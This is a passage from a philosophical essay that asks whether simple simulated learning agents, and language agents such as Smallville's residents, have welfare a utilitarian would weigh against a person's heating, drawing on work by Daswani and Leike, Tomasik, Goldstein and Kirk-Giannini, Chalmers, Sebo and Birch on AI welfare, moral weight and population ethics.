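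So on this definition, the agents in a computer can stay happy only if they keep underestimating their world, because good luck evens out. Ordinary learning removes the underestimate. Suppose an agent receives 0.7 points per step in a single unchanging situation whose true value is 7. If its estimate starts at 0 and rises by a tenth of each error, the errors add up to 70 by the time the estimate reaches 7. If the estimate rises by only a hundredth of each error, they add up to 700, so the slower learner is ten times as happy overall. If the estimate starts at 20 and moves by a tenth of each error, the errors add up to −130.

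The programmer can also stop the learning. Daswani and Leike point out that an agent will be happy at every step if its estimate is fixed below the value of receiving the worst possible reward for ever. On the grid the worst reward is −1, so that value is −10 when γ is 0.9. If the programmer fixes every estimate at −10 million, each agent's happiness is about a million per step. This looks like the label-only version, except that the programmer types in a large negative number to get a large positive one. Daswani and Leike say that such an agent would not act sensibly. With the same estimate for every situation, it would have no reason to head for a place where food is plentiful.

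Milder pessimism can make an agent less happy. In one example, an agent can stay where it is and receive no reward, or lose one point to reach a place where it can collect two points at every step. A slightly pessimistic agent never goes, and its happiness stays at zero for ever. A slightly optimistic agent goes, and is unhappy for one step and then happy for many, until it gets used to the reward. A utilitarian who accepted the definition might therefore let the agents discover the grid, erase what they had learned and start them again. Few people would want to forget their whole lives every week for the sake of pleasant surprises, even if they sometimes wish they could read a favourite novel again for the first time.

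### Evidence from people

Daswani and Leike tested their definition on data that the neuroscientist Robb Rutledge and his colleagues had collected from 18,420 people with a smartphone game. Each player started with 500 points and chose thirty times between a certain reward and a 50–50 gamble. Every two or three rounds, players rated their current happiness. Daswani and Leike left out 762 people whose ratings never varied after the first. For everyone else, the mean correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.56. Adding up the rewards so far, with older ones counting less, did slightly better at 0.59, and the model from Rutledge's group reached 0.60 with the help of three weights fitted to earlier human data.

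Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive. The expected reward in the game was close to zero, so receiving a large reward and doing better than expected were nearly the same thing.

Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, used a game that separates the two ideas better. Seventy-five people repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed how many points they would get if each car won, which varied at random, but they had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. Their happiness tracked how surprising the win or loss was more closely than the gap between the points they received and the points they could have expected. This supports the broad idea that happiness has more to do with learning than with reward, but it counts against Daswani and Leike's exact formula, under which an unexpected win of 90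 points should make an agent happier than an equally unexpected win of 10.

Other accounts attribute mood to different factors. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (2016) argues that mood depends on the cumulative impact of unexpected outcomes, so that several surprises in a row matter more than the latest one alone. *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* (2021) predicts happiness from recent rewards and a baseline for each person. Recent rewards had a clear effect on happiness ratings, but the model explained only about a quarter of the variation in those ratings.

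A person's usual level of happiness matters more to a utilitarian than to a psychologist who wants to predict the next rating. Daswani and Leike note that people tend to return to this level after good or bad events, as one would expect if they learn to predict their new circumstances. But the level differs from person to person, and the definition doesn't explain why. Under the definition, someone who has been content for forty years in a life without surprises would score about zero.

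None of these correlations could show where zero is, because they would be the same if every player had given ratings 20 points lower. Blain and Rutledge standardized each person's ratings before fitting their models, which makes sense for explaining ups and downs but removes any difference between a cheerful person and a miserable one.

### Pleasure without a minus sign

A hedonist may object that Daswani and Leike define happiness when pleasure is what matters. They distinguish the two and identify pleasure with reward. Tomasik also thinks that pleasure comes from the reward r rather than from the temporal difference error. In a trained animal, the brain's dopamine signal, which resembles that error, rises at the cue that food is coming and not when the animal eats, yet the main pleasure is in the eating. Similarly, a dinner exactly as good as we expected produces no error, but we still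 enjoy it.

I find this argument convincing about dinner, but it leaves the hedonist with an awkward choice between measuring pleasure by reward prediction error and measuring it by reward. Prediction error is zero when the reward matches what the agent expected, but in a familiar world it also averages out to zero over time. Reward continues in a familiar world, but its zero point is set by the programmer.

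The sign of a reward doesn't separate pleasure from pain, which leaves open what does. Tomasik gives the example of an agent that balances a pole, receiving 0 while the pole is up and −1 when it falls. Adding a constant would make all its rewards positive without affecting how it balances. He quotes the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who observes that if a robot still yelled for help when injured, shifting the numbers would not seem to have removed its pain.

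In a companion essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik applies the same point to David Pearce's hope that future beings could be motivated by "gradients of bliss", with every experience good but some better than others. A rabbit might get a reward of 1 for a day of eating grass, 0 for a neutral experience and −10,000 for being eaten by a fox. Adding 10,000 to each reward would make them 10,001, 10,000 and 0, so none would be negative. In a program this takes one line of code, and the rabbit would run from the fox exactly as before. It seems doubtful that this change alone would abolish suffering.

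Besides asking whether an agent prefers an experience to nothing, Tomasik considers three ways to distinguish good experiences from bad ones. The first is to count an experience as bad if the agent tries to escape it and have less of it in future. Injury has to be bad in this sense, because an agent that found repairs rewarding would injure itself in order to make them. But avoiding one thing is often the same as seeking another. The pole-balancer may be seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one, and the agents on the grid may be seeking food or avoiding hunger.

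Brains may also have separate systems for good and bad. A nerve cell cannot fire at a negative rate, so one signal cannot easily carry both large rewards and large punishments. Tomasik cites a model by Daw and colleagues in which the total error is dopamine minus serotonin, another chemical messenger. In his companion essay he adds that pain receptors may signal only bad things, while sweetness receptors usually signal good ones, so an animal could have a natural neutral point between a very faint burn and a very faint sweetness. The grid agents have only one number that goes up and down. The programmer could easily give each agent one counter for food and another for hunger, and subtract the second from the first, but it seems doubtful that such a small change would make them able to suffer.

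The other possibility is that pain differs from pleasure because of everything else that happens in the brain at the same time. Fear, guilt and toothache are all bad, but each comes with its own pattern of thoughts and bodily reactions. Depressed people also behave differently from happy ones, whereas the pole-balancer behaves identically before and after the shift. According to the companion essay, such a simple agent may not fit the concept of happiness or suffering very well. On this view, things could go well or badly for the agents on the grid even if the agents are neither happy nor unhappy.

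Tomasik thinks our uncertainty is a reason for caution before running vast numbers of learning agents, perhaps even ones that receive only positive rewards. This should trouble supporters of the happy computer, who may be multiplying misery even if every reward is positive.

### What the utilitarian has to add up

Line 3 of the objection is the claim that there can be enough simulated welfare to outweigh human interests. Some comparisons inside the program require few assumptions. If the programmer wants to know which of two arrangements of food is better for the same thousand agents over the same 1,000 steps, he can compare their total rewards without knowing which total corresponds to zero welfare. If the agents average 700 under one arrangement and 600 under the other, subtracting 1 from the reward at each step changes the averages to −300 and −400, but the first is still higher. He only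 has to assume that a point means the same for each of these identical agents.

Deciding whether to add agents is harder. Doubling their number turns a total reward of 700,000 into 1,400,000, which looks like an improvement. If the same rewards are described as totaling −300,000, doubling turns that into −600,000, which looks much worse. A total utilitarian needs a zero point to choose between these descriptions and to decide whether to keep the program running.

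She also needs a common unit to compare the agents with the tenant of the cold flat. The agents outweighed his loss of 100 units earlier only because each was assumed to gain 0.2, and nothing in the program establishes that figure. If each gains only 0.02, their total gain is 20, and the electricity should go to the heating.

Tomasik's companion essay makes the same point about pairs of agents. An agent with rewards between −10 and 2 doesn't necessarily matter more than one with rewards between −1 and 0.2, because a programmer could multiply the second agent's rewards by 1,000 without affecting how it works. Tomasik allows that if rewards come only in discrete steps, an agent with more steps might have a bigger scale in some objective sense. The agents on the grid have three possible rewards, so their scale would be small by this measure. However, the programmer could give them thousands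 more by making the reward depend on how fresh the food was, and it isn't obvious that this would make their lives matter more.

Another option is to give every being the same range, with 0 for the worst life it could have and 1 for the best. An agent on the grid could then gain or lose as much as the tenant, and the interests of a thousand agents would easily outweigh his. Giving every being the same range is a substantial moral claim, and reading the agents' code can't show whether it is true.

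The utilitarian might instead treat the zero and the unit as unknown facts and calculate an expected total. This makes sense if there is a fact about how much the agents feel, but the rewards are poor evidence of it. If she has no reason to prefer the reading that gives 700 to the one that gives −300, she has to weigh the chance that the program does good against the chance that it does harm.

Utilitarians can't rely too heavily on the rescaling argument, because it also applies to people. We can multiply the numbers that represent someone's preferences by ten, or add a constant to them, and they will still represent the same preferences. If that ruled out all comparisons, nobody could say that the tenant loses more from a freezing night than his neighbour loses from a dripping tap. We make such comparisons by relying on the fact that people have similar bodies, react in similar ways and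 can tell each other how bad something was. The agents on the grid resemble us mainly in repeating what has brought them rewards. A critic can still say how much welfare each agent has, and in what units, but as in the stipulated version, those amounts come from his story and not from the program.

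## Which simulated agents have a welfare that counts

Before measuring the agents' welfare, a utilitarian has to know whether they have any, which depends partly on what welfare is. Besides hedonism and the preference (or desire-satisfaction) view, *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses the objective-list view. On this view, a life goes well if it contains things that are intrinsically good for the person, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement.

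### What each theory asks of an agent

The agents in the label-only version don't have a welfare that counts on any of the three theories. They wander at random whatever their value of h, so nothing in the program functions as pleasure. They don't seem to want anything either. According to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and agents that move at random have no such disposition. They also don't learn or achieve anything, since they reach food only by accident.

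The learning version's agents have the strongest claim to welfare on a desire-satisfaction view. They head for food when it is near, and would take another route if it were elsewhere. On Stalnaker's account, this may be enough for them to want food, so that their lives go better when they eat. The programmer then can't improve their lives by adding a million to every h, because that gives them no food. But the agents may instead want a higher h. If the programmer added a cell that adds ten points to h but contains no food, the agents would learn to keep returning to it and ignore the food, which suggests that they wanted a higher h all along.

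Many philosophers set a higher standard for desire. Daniel Dennett credits a system with beliefs and desires only if doing so explains its behaviour better than treating it as a mechanism does. That excludes thermometers, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that earthworms meet this standard. An agent on the grid is far simpler than an earthworm, and a short table of numbers predicts most of its moves.

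Chris Heathwood thinks that a disposition to act isn't enough for the kind of desire that matters to welfare. Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off, and it is hard to believe that each radio he turns on improves his life. Heathwood therefore counts only desires for things that genuinely attract a person. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that one way to apply this to programs is to ask whether an agent acts because it has reasoned about how to reach a goal, rather than from rote habit. An agent that merely repeats whichever move brought points last time seems to act more from habit, but one that used a map of the grid to plan its route might pass the test.

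Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is, so the same program could be full of pleasure on Timothy Schroeder's theory and contain none on Ben Bramble's. Bramble thinks that all pleasant experiences share a particular sensation, while Shelly Kagan compares pleasantness to loudness, which every sound has to some degree although there is no separate sound of loudness. Nothing in the grid program looks like either. Other hedonists explain pleasure through desire, because a hot bath and a crossword are both pleasant but hardly feel alike. On Schroeder's version, pleasure is the representation of an increase in how far one is getting what one wants. If the agents have desires at all, their temporal difference error comes fairly close to this, since it measures whether things are going better than they had expected.

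On an objective-list view, the learning agents might have a little knowledge, because their estimates of where food lies become accurate through a reliable method. They might even have achievements. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss Voyager, a program that plays Minecraft and stores instructions for each item it learns to make, which it can then use to make harder ones. They think it does well by the standards of perfectionism, the theory that a good life develops the capacities of one's own kind. An agent on the grid that has found the best route to food also does well by that standard, because it has done everything an agent of its kind can do. Few people would conclude that it has a better life than a human who has wasted half her talents, so perfectionists need a way to compare different kinds of being.

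In the stipulated version, the agents really feel happy. That is enough for a hedonist to count their welfare, but other theories may require more. Fred Feldman imagines a philosopher, Stoicus, who wants peace and quiet without any pleasure, gets it and dies content. If his life goes well, pleasure isn't necessary for welfare. The happy computer could contain the opposite case, an agent that feels blissful all day but doesn't care about feeling blissful. On a desire-satisfaction view, this bliss doesn't benefit the agent. To avoid this problem, the critic has to stipulate that the agents also want their happiness. Even then, an objective-list theorist may think that their lives lack most of what makes a life good.

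### Zombies and Vulcans

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers uses two imaginary kinds of being to find out how much consciousness and feeling matter. One is the philosophical zombie, a near-duplicate of a human being that has no experiences. In his example, a runaway trolley is heading for a conscious human, and you can switch it to another track, where it will kill five zombies. When Chalmers polled people, most said they would kill the zombies, but a few thought that zombies count as much as humans and would let the human die.

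The case supports a weak conclusion, that conscious beings matter more than beings without consciousness. Chalmers also draws a strong one, that beings without consciousness do not matter at all, but the poll doesn't establish this. Someone who thought a zombie mattered a tenth as much as a human would also switch, because five zombies would count for half a person, but not if there were eleven. Chalmers tries a harder choice, between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies. Some people still kill the zombies, others switch to killing the chicken, and his own intuition wavers.

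If zombies matter slightly, the happy computer's program might outweigh the tenant of the cold flat once it has enough agents, even if those agents feel nothing. But adding such agents makes no difference if zombies don't matter at all.

Chalmers's other beings are philosophical Vulcans, named after Mr Spock's people in *Star Trek*. They are conscious and may think about science all day, but they never feel pleasure, pain or any other good or bad emotion. They still have goals, such as advancing science or raising a family. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work, and that a Vulcan matters about as much as an ordinary human. He is arguing against the view of Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer that only beings who can suffer or enjoy themselves have moral status.

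A hedonistic utilitarian can object to the killing's effects on others but must say that the Vulcan himself loses nothing. A desire-satisfaction utilitarian has a better answer, because the Vulcan wants to go on living. Chalmers then imagines a Vulcan who doesn't care whether he lives or dies, and thinks it would still be monstrous to kill him. An objective-list theorist could say that this Vulcan loses knowledge and intellectual work. The case is awkward for other utilitarians, because Chalmers gives moral status to a being who, on their views, has no welfare to add up. They might reply that our horror comes from a general rule against killing people, which has good effects in ordinary life. This reply is plausible for a being who talks to us about physics, but much less plausible for an agent on the grid.

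Suppose, though, that each agent on the grid had a faint experience of the colour of its cell but no feelings about it. On Chalmers's view, the agents would have at least minimal moral status. But that would not tell us whether a higher h was good for them.

Chalmers also asks whether we may kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human. He answers no, arguing that a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious in the same way as the original. Some people may find it unreasonable to let a human die for some computer processes. He suggests they imagine that we are simulated and that our creators are deciding whether to kill five of us to save one of them. This is a good way to expose prejudice against simulated humans, but it works badly for the agents in the grid, because nobody can seriously wonder whether he is an agent that stores nothing but a table of food.

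### What the agents are made of

Some people would exclude every simulated being because it is not alive. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue against this for AIs with human-like reasoning and a human-like capacity for joy and suffering. Their argument has two premises:

1. If one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another does not, there must be a relevant difference between them that justifies this.
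2. Some possible AIs differ from humans in no relevant respect.

It follows that some possible AIs deserve about as much moral consideration as humans do. Critics usually attack the second premise because rejecting the first would make ethics arbitrary.

One objection is that biology is itself the relevant difference. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that a being's body matters morally only through its effects on the being's psychology and social relationships. Nobody loses moral status by getting an artificial leg. They argue that the same would be true of someone who had a damaged part of her brain replaced, if the new part made the same contribution to her mind. Surgeons could repeat such replacements until she was wholly artificial, without reducing her rights at any step.

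A more serious objection is that biology matters because consciousness depends on it. Searle's view that no program is enough for a mind can lead to this objection, and someone who accepts the objection will deny that the woman is still conscious after all the replacements. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that even Searle sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't understand a language. Their argument needs only one possible AI that is relevantly like us, and future engineers might grow one from biological parts.

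That answer defends their conclusion but does little to show that the agents simulated by the happy computer, which runs a program on ordinary chips, have welfare. If feeling requires living cells, an artificial organism could deserve full consideration, but no program's simulated agents would have welfare, so line 2 of the objection would be false. Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that one could strengthen their second premise to cover beings who live entirely in simulated worlds. One would then have to argue directly that such beings can be conscious.

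The first premise does create a difficulty for utilitarians. Schwitzgebel and Garza use it as a test that requires anyone who gives one being less consideration than another to point to a relevant difference. Most of us can do this easily for the agents on the grid, which have no friends, no plans for next year and no idea that they exist. A hedonistic utilitarian can't rely on any of these facts directly, because if an agent really has a unit of pleasure, its lack of friends doesn't make that unit worth less.

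Copies are also a problem for the total utilitarian. If someone splits into five nearly identical people and one of them dies ten minutes later, Schwitzgebel and Garza find that death less tragic than the death of a unique person. Similarly, if a programmer copies an agent on the grid a million times, many people will feel that the copies add little, but a total utilitarian values a million equal pleasures a million times as much as one.

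### Agents that want things and may feel nothing

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that some existing programs, called language agents, probably have welfare. These combine a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, with records of what the agent has seen, wants and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a written life story and a growing file of observations. The language model picks out the important memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day.

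One resident started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met everyone in town, invited them, asked what they would like to do and worked their answers into its plans. A sentence in its file stated the goal, and that sentence helped cause all this behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on most leading theories of desire, the resident therefore wanted to hold the party. On a desire-satisfaction view, it was better off when the party took place.

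This might be true even if the resident had no more experience than a zombie. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the requirement that a being must be conscious to have welfare, and give several arguments:

- Most philosophers of welfare already accept that things can go better or worse for us without any change in our experience. Someone whose desires come true while she is asleep may say on waking that her life has improved.
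- If a being can possess something that makes lives go better, such as a satisfied desire, it would be strange to say that it has no welfare.
- Suppose that a zombie with ordinary human goals acquires a single, permanent experience of a white field. This doesn't seem to affect whether its achievements are good for it. If consciousness were the missing condition, it should.

Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that these arguments fail, and that dropping the consciousness requirement leads to stranger results than keeping it. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) goes further and argues that the leading versions of all three theories of welfare do not imply that current systems have welfare.

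A defender of consciousness can also reply that the white field makes no difference because it has nothing to do with the zombie's goals. Suppose instead that the zombie begins to feel longing when it lacks what it wants and relief when it gets it. That does seem to make a difference, because the zombie now minds how things turn out. This suggests that a desire contributes to welfare only if whoever has it can feel its pull. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini regard such special conditions on desire as ad hoc. But Heathwood had a separate reason for one, the case of the man with the radios, and it is natural to say that he lacks any feeling that a playing radio would be nice. The sleeper is no counterexample, since she cares about her desires when she is awake.

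Fiction raises another problem. A novelist might give her characters detailed beliefs and desires and work out step by step what each would do. If a Smallville resident has welfare, why don't these characters? Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer with the example of a marionette, which has no mind however cleverly it moves, because the puppeteer's thoughts about its movements fully explain them. They propose that a being has its own beliefs and desires only if we can explain its behaviour without mentioning someone else's thoughts about that behaviour.

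The agents on the grid pass this test, since the programmer does not know where any of them will go next. Smallville is a harder case because one language model works out what every resident will do, much as the novelist does. If the model has thoughts about the residents, they are its puppets, so they have minds of their own only if the model has no mind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who compare the model to a cerebral cortex, could say that it is part of each resident, but then all the residents would share one cortex.

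The dispute affects whether a critic of utilitarianism has to stipulate that the simulated agents have feelings. If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right, a computer full of successful party planners could have a claim on the tenant's electricity even though none of them felt anything. Many readers will find that more absurd than the original case, but this is an objection to one theory of welfare and doesn't affect hedonistic utilitarianism.

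### Characters that matter a tiny amount

Tomasik gives game characters a tiny moral weight and doesn't look for a line between agents that count and agents that don't. In the simple game *Squirrel Eat Squirrel*, the squirrels walk about at random and either get eaten or cause damage when they bump into the player. Tomasik says we can describe them adequately as physical objects, like colliding planets. The Hammer Brothers in *Super Mario Bros.* turn to face Mario and eventually chase him, so it begins to make sense to say that they are after him. The squirrels and the Hammer Brothers differ much as the label-only and learning versions do, except that the Hammer Brothers don't learn.

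He also distinguishes game characters from actors. An actor who screams on stage isn't hurt, and has extra machinery in his brain that lets him imitate an injury. A game character really does lose health and recoil, and would have recoiled differently from a different blow. But if its scream is only a scripted sound, the scream doesn't strengthen the case for counting the character's welfare.

One might expect a tiny moral weight to mean a tiny pain, like a pinprick. Tomasik disagrees. A character facing death would give up almost anything to avoid it, if it were clever enough to make the trade, so he treats its suffering as extreme for that character. He reduces its importance by a separate weight, w, which reflects how simple the character is. This matters to people who think that pains below some threshold, T, never add up to anything serious. If S is how much a character suffers on its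 own scale, he proposes:

total = sum of w × S, over every character whose S is above T

Suppose a character's suffering S is 90 out of 100, the threshold T is 50 and the weight w is one billionth. A trillion such characters add 90,000 to the total, as much as a thousand humans suffering at 90. If we multiplied by w before applying the threshold, each character would fall far below 50 and the total would be zero. Tomasik thinks that would be a mistake, because a being vastly more sophisticated than us could use the same method to dismiss any number of tortured humans as pinpricks.

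Tomasik attributes these weights to his own prejudice in favour of complex minds, but an impartial utilitarian can't justify them that way. She could argue that simple agents feel less, but Tomasik rejects the claim that their pains are tiny. He compares their pains to the colours bees see, which presumably aren't duller than ours just because bees' brains do less with them.

For now, the number of game characters limits their importance. They exist only while people are playing, and a game runs at most a couple of highly intelligent ones at a time. The happy computer doesn't need players, so it isn't limited in this way.

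### A small chance of a great deal of welfare

Someone who has followed these arguments may reasonably be unsure whether a given program has welfare. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) reports that many experts now regard AI welfare as a realistic possibility in the near future. For the grid, the chance is surely much smaller, but a utilitarian who acts on expected welfare has to multiply it by everything else:

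expected welfare = p × amount per agent × number of agents

Here p is the probability that the agents feel anything. Suppose p is one in a million, each agent would have a hundredth of a human's welfare, and the computer runs a trillion of them:

0.000001 × 0.01 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 10,000

The program's expected welfare equals that of 10,000 humans over the same period. If the cold took away everything good about the tenant's night, he would lose one unit of welfare.

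The agents all run the same program, so probably either all of them feel something or none do. The chance is 999,999 in a million that the electricity does nobody any good, and one in a million that it produces as much welfare as ten billion humans have. The average is the welfare of 10,000 humans, but neither outcome produces that amount. An insurer with a million customers is in a different position, because it can count on the number of claims staying fairly close to the average.

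The figure for p is also little more than a guess, since nobody has evidence that distinguishes one in a million from one in a trillion. If it were one in a trillion, the expected welfare would be a hundredth of a human unit and the tenant could have his heating. The critic can respond to a smaller p by adding agents, but then the decision depends entirely on how the number of agents he made up compares with the probability the utilitarian made up.

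The agents might also suffer. The decision depends on the expected difference that running the program makes. In the label-only version, even if the computer feels something, we have no reason to think that a higher h makes the feeling better. The good and bad possibilities cancel out, so the expected gain is roughly zero however large the program is. In the learning version, the utilitarian might think that agents who find plenty of food are slightly more likely to be happy than miserable. If she puts the odds at 51 to 49, with joy and misery of equal size, the expected gain falls from 10,000 units to 200, which still outweighs the tenant's interests.

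The same arithmetic applies to insects. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong 2025) starts from an estimate of 10^19 insects. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, insects together have as much as 10^13 humans, over a thousand times the human population. Even if there is only a 10% chance that they do, their expected capacity is still more than a hundred times that of all humans.

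### Pascal's bugging

Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, calls the extreme form of this problem Pascal's bugging, which he adapts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's story of Pascal's mugging. A mugger asks for $10 and promises to bring back $20 tomorrow. You refuse, because he probably won't. He then promises larger and larger sums. You believe him less each time, but if the sums grow faster than your confidence falls, you eventually maximize your expected profit by handing over the money.

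Sebo replaces the mugger's promise with nematodes, microscopic worms with about 300 neurons each. They are very unlikely to be sentient, and if they are, each probably has very little welfare. But there are so many that they may contain most of the neurons on Earth. With large enough numbers, a utilitarian who maximizes expected welfare would have to put them before humans, other things being equal. Unlike the benefit the mugger promises, the nematodes certainly exist, and the doubt is whether anything can benefit them. The same is true of the happy computer, except that a programmer can make its population as large as the hardware allows.

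Sebo is willing to accept that such tiny probabilities sometimes dominate our choices, though many people think they should not. He argues that every moral theory has some implications that seem implausible, and that humans would probably find this one implausible even if it were true, because we are biased in our own favour. He thinks it would be rash to give microbes no chance of being sentient. He expects utilitarians to avoid many of the consequences in practice, since we know little about how to help microbes, and looking after humans now may be the best way to benefit enormous numbers of other beings later.

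These practical points also help the tenant, since nobody knows how to make the agents on the grid happy, and a society that freezes its citizens won't run computers for long. But if researchers discovered what made the agents' lives go well, a utilitarian who had relied on not knowing would have to turn off the heating.

### Ignoring very small chances

One could instead treat every probability below some cut-off as zero. Sebo told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that proposed cut-offs range from about one in 10,000 to one in 10 quadrillion, and that some people think there should be none. He and Robert Long had argued that an AI system deserves some consideration once it has a one-in-1,000 chance of being sentient. Similarly, driving drunk is wrong even if the driver has only a one-in-1,000 chance of killing someone. Sebo called the figure semi-arbitrary and said they chose it partly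 to persuade sceptics.

A cut-off of one in 10,000 excludes the trillion agents with a one-in-a-million chance of feeling anything. But if a new experiment raised their chance from just below the cut-off to just above it, the expected welfare of the program would jump from zero to a million human units, even though our opinion of the agents had hardly changed.

The result also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose there are ten rival theories of consciousness on which the agents would feel something, each with a one-in-50,000 chance of being true. If we consider the theories separately, we ignore all ten. But the chance that the agents feel something is one in 5,000 if we consider the theories together, and we then have to take it seriously.

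Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, raises the further problem that someone who gives a possibility zero probability will refuse every bet on it, however good the terms. She would not pay a penny for a ticket worth a trillion pounds if the agents turned out to be conscious. She would also let the programmer run a trillion agents through what might be torture to save that penny. Most people who want to ignore tiny chances of happiness in a computer would hesitate to do that.

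The cut-off can't protect utilitarianism from a better-designed example, because the critic can replace the agents on the grid with more sophisticated ones that have a one-in-1,000 chance of feeling something. A trillion of them have an expected welfare of ten million human units. If the thought experiment stipulates that the agents feel something, the probability is one and there is nothing to discount.

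### Precaution in proportion

Another approach is to take reasonable precautions instead of multiplying. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine you are watching a video of what looks like a person in a room. If you press a button, you win $10 and the person is tortured. You think there is a 90% chance that the person is only a robotic dummy. Pressing the button would still be wrong. They think we can reasonably be at least 10% confident that some current AI systems have welfare, so they recommend extreme caution in how we treat them.

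The case is convincing because the probability is fairly high and the precaution costs only $10. In the happy-computer case, the probability is much lower and a person needs the heating. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch tries to allow for such differences. He asks for precautions proportionate to the risk when there is a realistic, evidence-based possibility that a being is sentient, and he would let panels of ordinary citizens decide what is proportionate. The grid program would probably not qualify for protection, because Birch requires an AI system to have features that a serious theory of consciousness links to sentience.

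Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that nearly everything depends on the word "proportionate". If a trolley will kill either your neighbour or ten million ants, it isn't obvious which is the cautious choice. Citizens' panels would save the neighbour, and would never agree to demolish London for the sake of its insects. But a panel that weighted each species by its numbers, its chance of being sentient and its capacity for feeling would have about a hundred times as many members representing insects as humans, and an impartial visitor from space might side with the insects.

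A utilitarian who adopts Birch's approach therefore has to choose what "proportionate" means. If it means in proportion to expected welfare, the 10,000 units count again and the tenant loses his heating. If it means whatever a human panel finds reasonable, he keeps his heating, but the panel may be giving human welfare extra weight, which line 1 forbids. She could defend the panel as the best procedure for biased and ignorant people, much as utilitarians defend familiar moral rules. That defence would give us a reason to follow the panel's decision, but it wouldn't show that the decision was right.

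Birch's principles are also about avoiding suffering. Under them, the programmer might be obliged not to run agents that could be miserable, but nobody has to give up electricity so that agents can be happy. Most people will find this limit sensible, but a classical utilitarian needs a further argument for it, because her theory counts a unit of missed happiness as just as great a loss as a unit of suffering.

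## Duties to create, keep running or make way for happy programs

Suppose the agents really are happy, as in the stipulated version, and that we know how happy they are. A utilitarian might then have a duty to write the program, to keep it running, to avoid replacing it with a happier one, or to give it resources that people need. Line 4 of the objection, that a utilitarian must sometimes serve the computer even when people are worse off as a result, covers all four duties. But she can accept some and reject others, depending on how she counts beings who may never exist.

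### Three ways of counting

A total utilitarian counts everyone's welfare, including that of beings who will exist only if we create them. An average utilitarian wants the highest average welfare among all who ever live. Singer (2011) also describes a "prior existence" view in *Taking Life*, a chapter on killing animals. On this view, we should do our best for those who already exist or will exist whatever we decide.

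Suppose there are a thousand people, each with a lifetime welfare of 50. A programmer can write a program that creates a thousand agents, each of whom gains one unit of welfare in the first year and another in the second. Running the program for one year raises total welfare from 50,000 to 51,000 but lowers the average from 50 to 25.5. A total utilitarian should therefore want him to write it, while an average utilitarian should want him not to. On the prior-existence view, the agents' happiness gives him no reason either way.

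Running the program for a second year raises the total to 52,000 and the average to 26. The agents now exist, so keeping the program running is better on all three views, provided nobody else needs the electricity.

But suppose the programmer could instead delete the agents after one year and use the computer for a thousand new ones, who would gain three units each. The total would then be 54,000, so a total utilitarian would replace them. The deleted agents still count among those who have lived, so the average would fall to 18. Replacement would give a higher average than keeping them only if each new agent gained more than 27 units. The prior-existence view counts the year of happiness the old agents would lose but not the new agents' gains.

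| Supposed duty | Total | Average | Prior existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the program | Yes, if it adds more welfare than it costs | Only if it raises the average | No |
| Keep it running | Yes, unless the computer has a better use | Yes, if the same agents gain more than others lose | Yes, if the same agents gain more than others lose |
| Not replace it with a happier one | No | Yes, unless the new agents are far happier | Yes |
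| Divert resources to it from people | Yes, if the agents gain more than people lose | Yes for existing agents who gain more; for new ones, only if the average rises | Yes for existing agents who gain more; no for new ones |

Average utilitarianism doesn't require us to fill the world with mildly happy programs, but it has few defenders. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, imagine a world whose only inhabitant is in excruciating pain. On the average view, we could improve this world by creating a million more people whose pain is very slightly less bad. The same would be true if a programmer created a million agents in such pain.

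Under the prior-existence view, the tenant of the cold flat need not give up his heating for programs that nobody has written, but he may have to for one that is already running. Before the program starts, he has a good objection to it, because he already exists and would lose his heating. If the programmer runs it anyway, the agents then exist and their gain of 200 units outweighs his loss of 100, just as it does for a total utilitarian, so the electricity should go to the computer.

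### Happy programs and miserable ones

Most people see nothing wrong with not writing a happy program, but think it would be wrong to write one whose agents were in constant agony. Philosophers notice the same asymmetry in views about having children. According to *How important is population ethics* (2014), many people who deny that adding a happy life makes the world better still think that adding an utterly miserable one makes it worse.

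One defence is that existing can't be better for anyone than never existing, so nobody misses out if the programmer never runs the happy agents. But then existing can't be worse for anyone either, so the defence gives him no reason to avoid creating agents in agony. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals*, rejects prior-existence utilitarianism partly for this reason. A defender could add that a life of agony is bad for whoever lives it, even if we can't compare it with not existing. But a happy life is then good for whoever lives it, and it is hard to see why only the badness should count.

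Derek Parfit's case of two women, which Singer retells, casts doubt on the idea that the difference lies in who can complain. On that view, a miserable agent would have a complaint against its programmer, whereas an agent that never existed could not complain. In Parfit's case, one woman is pregnant and can take a harmless pill to cure a defect in the fetus. The other is about to conceive a child who will have the same defect, but if she waits three months she will have a different child without it. Neither woman bothers. They seem to have acted equally wrongly, but only the first child can complain that her mother should have given her a better life. The second child has a life worth living and would not have existed if her mother had waited.

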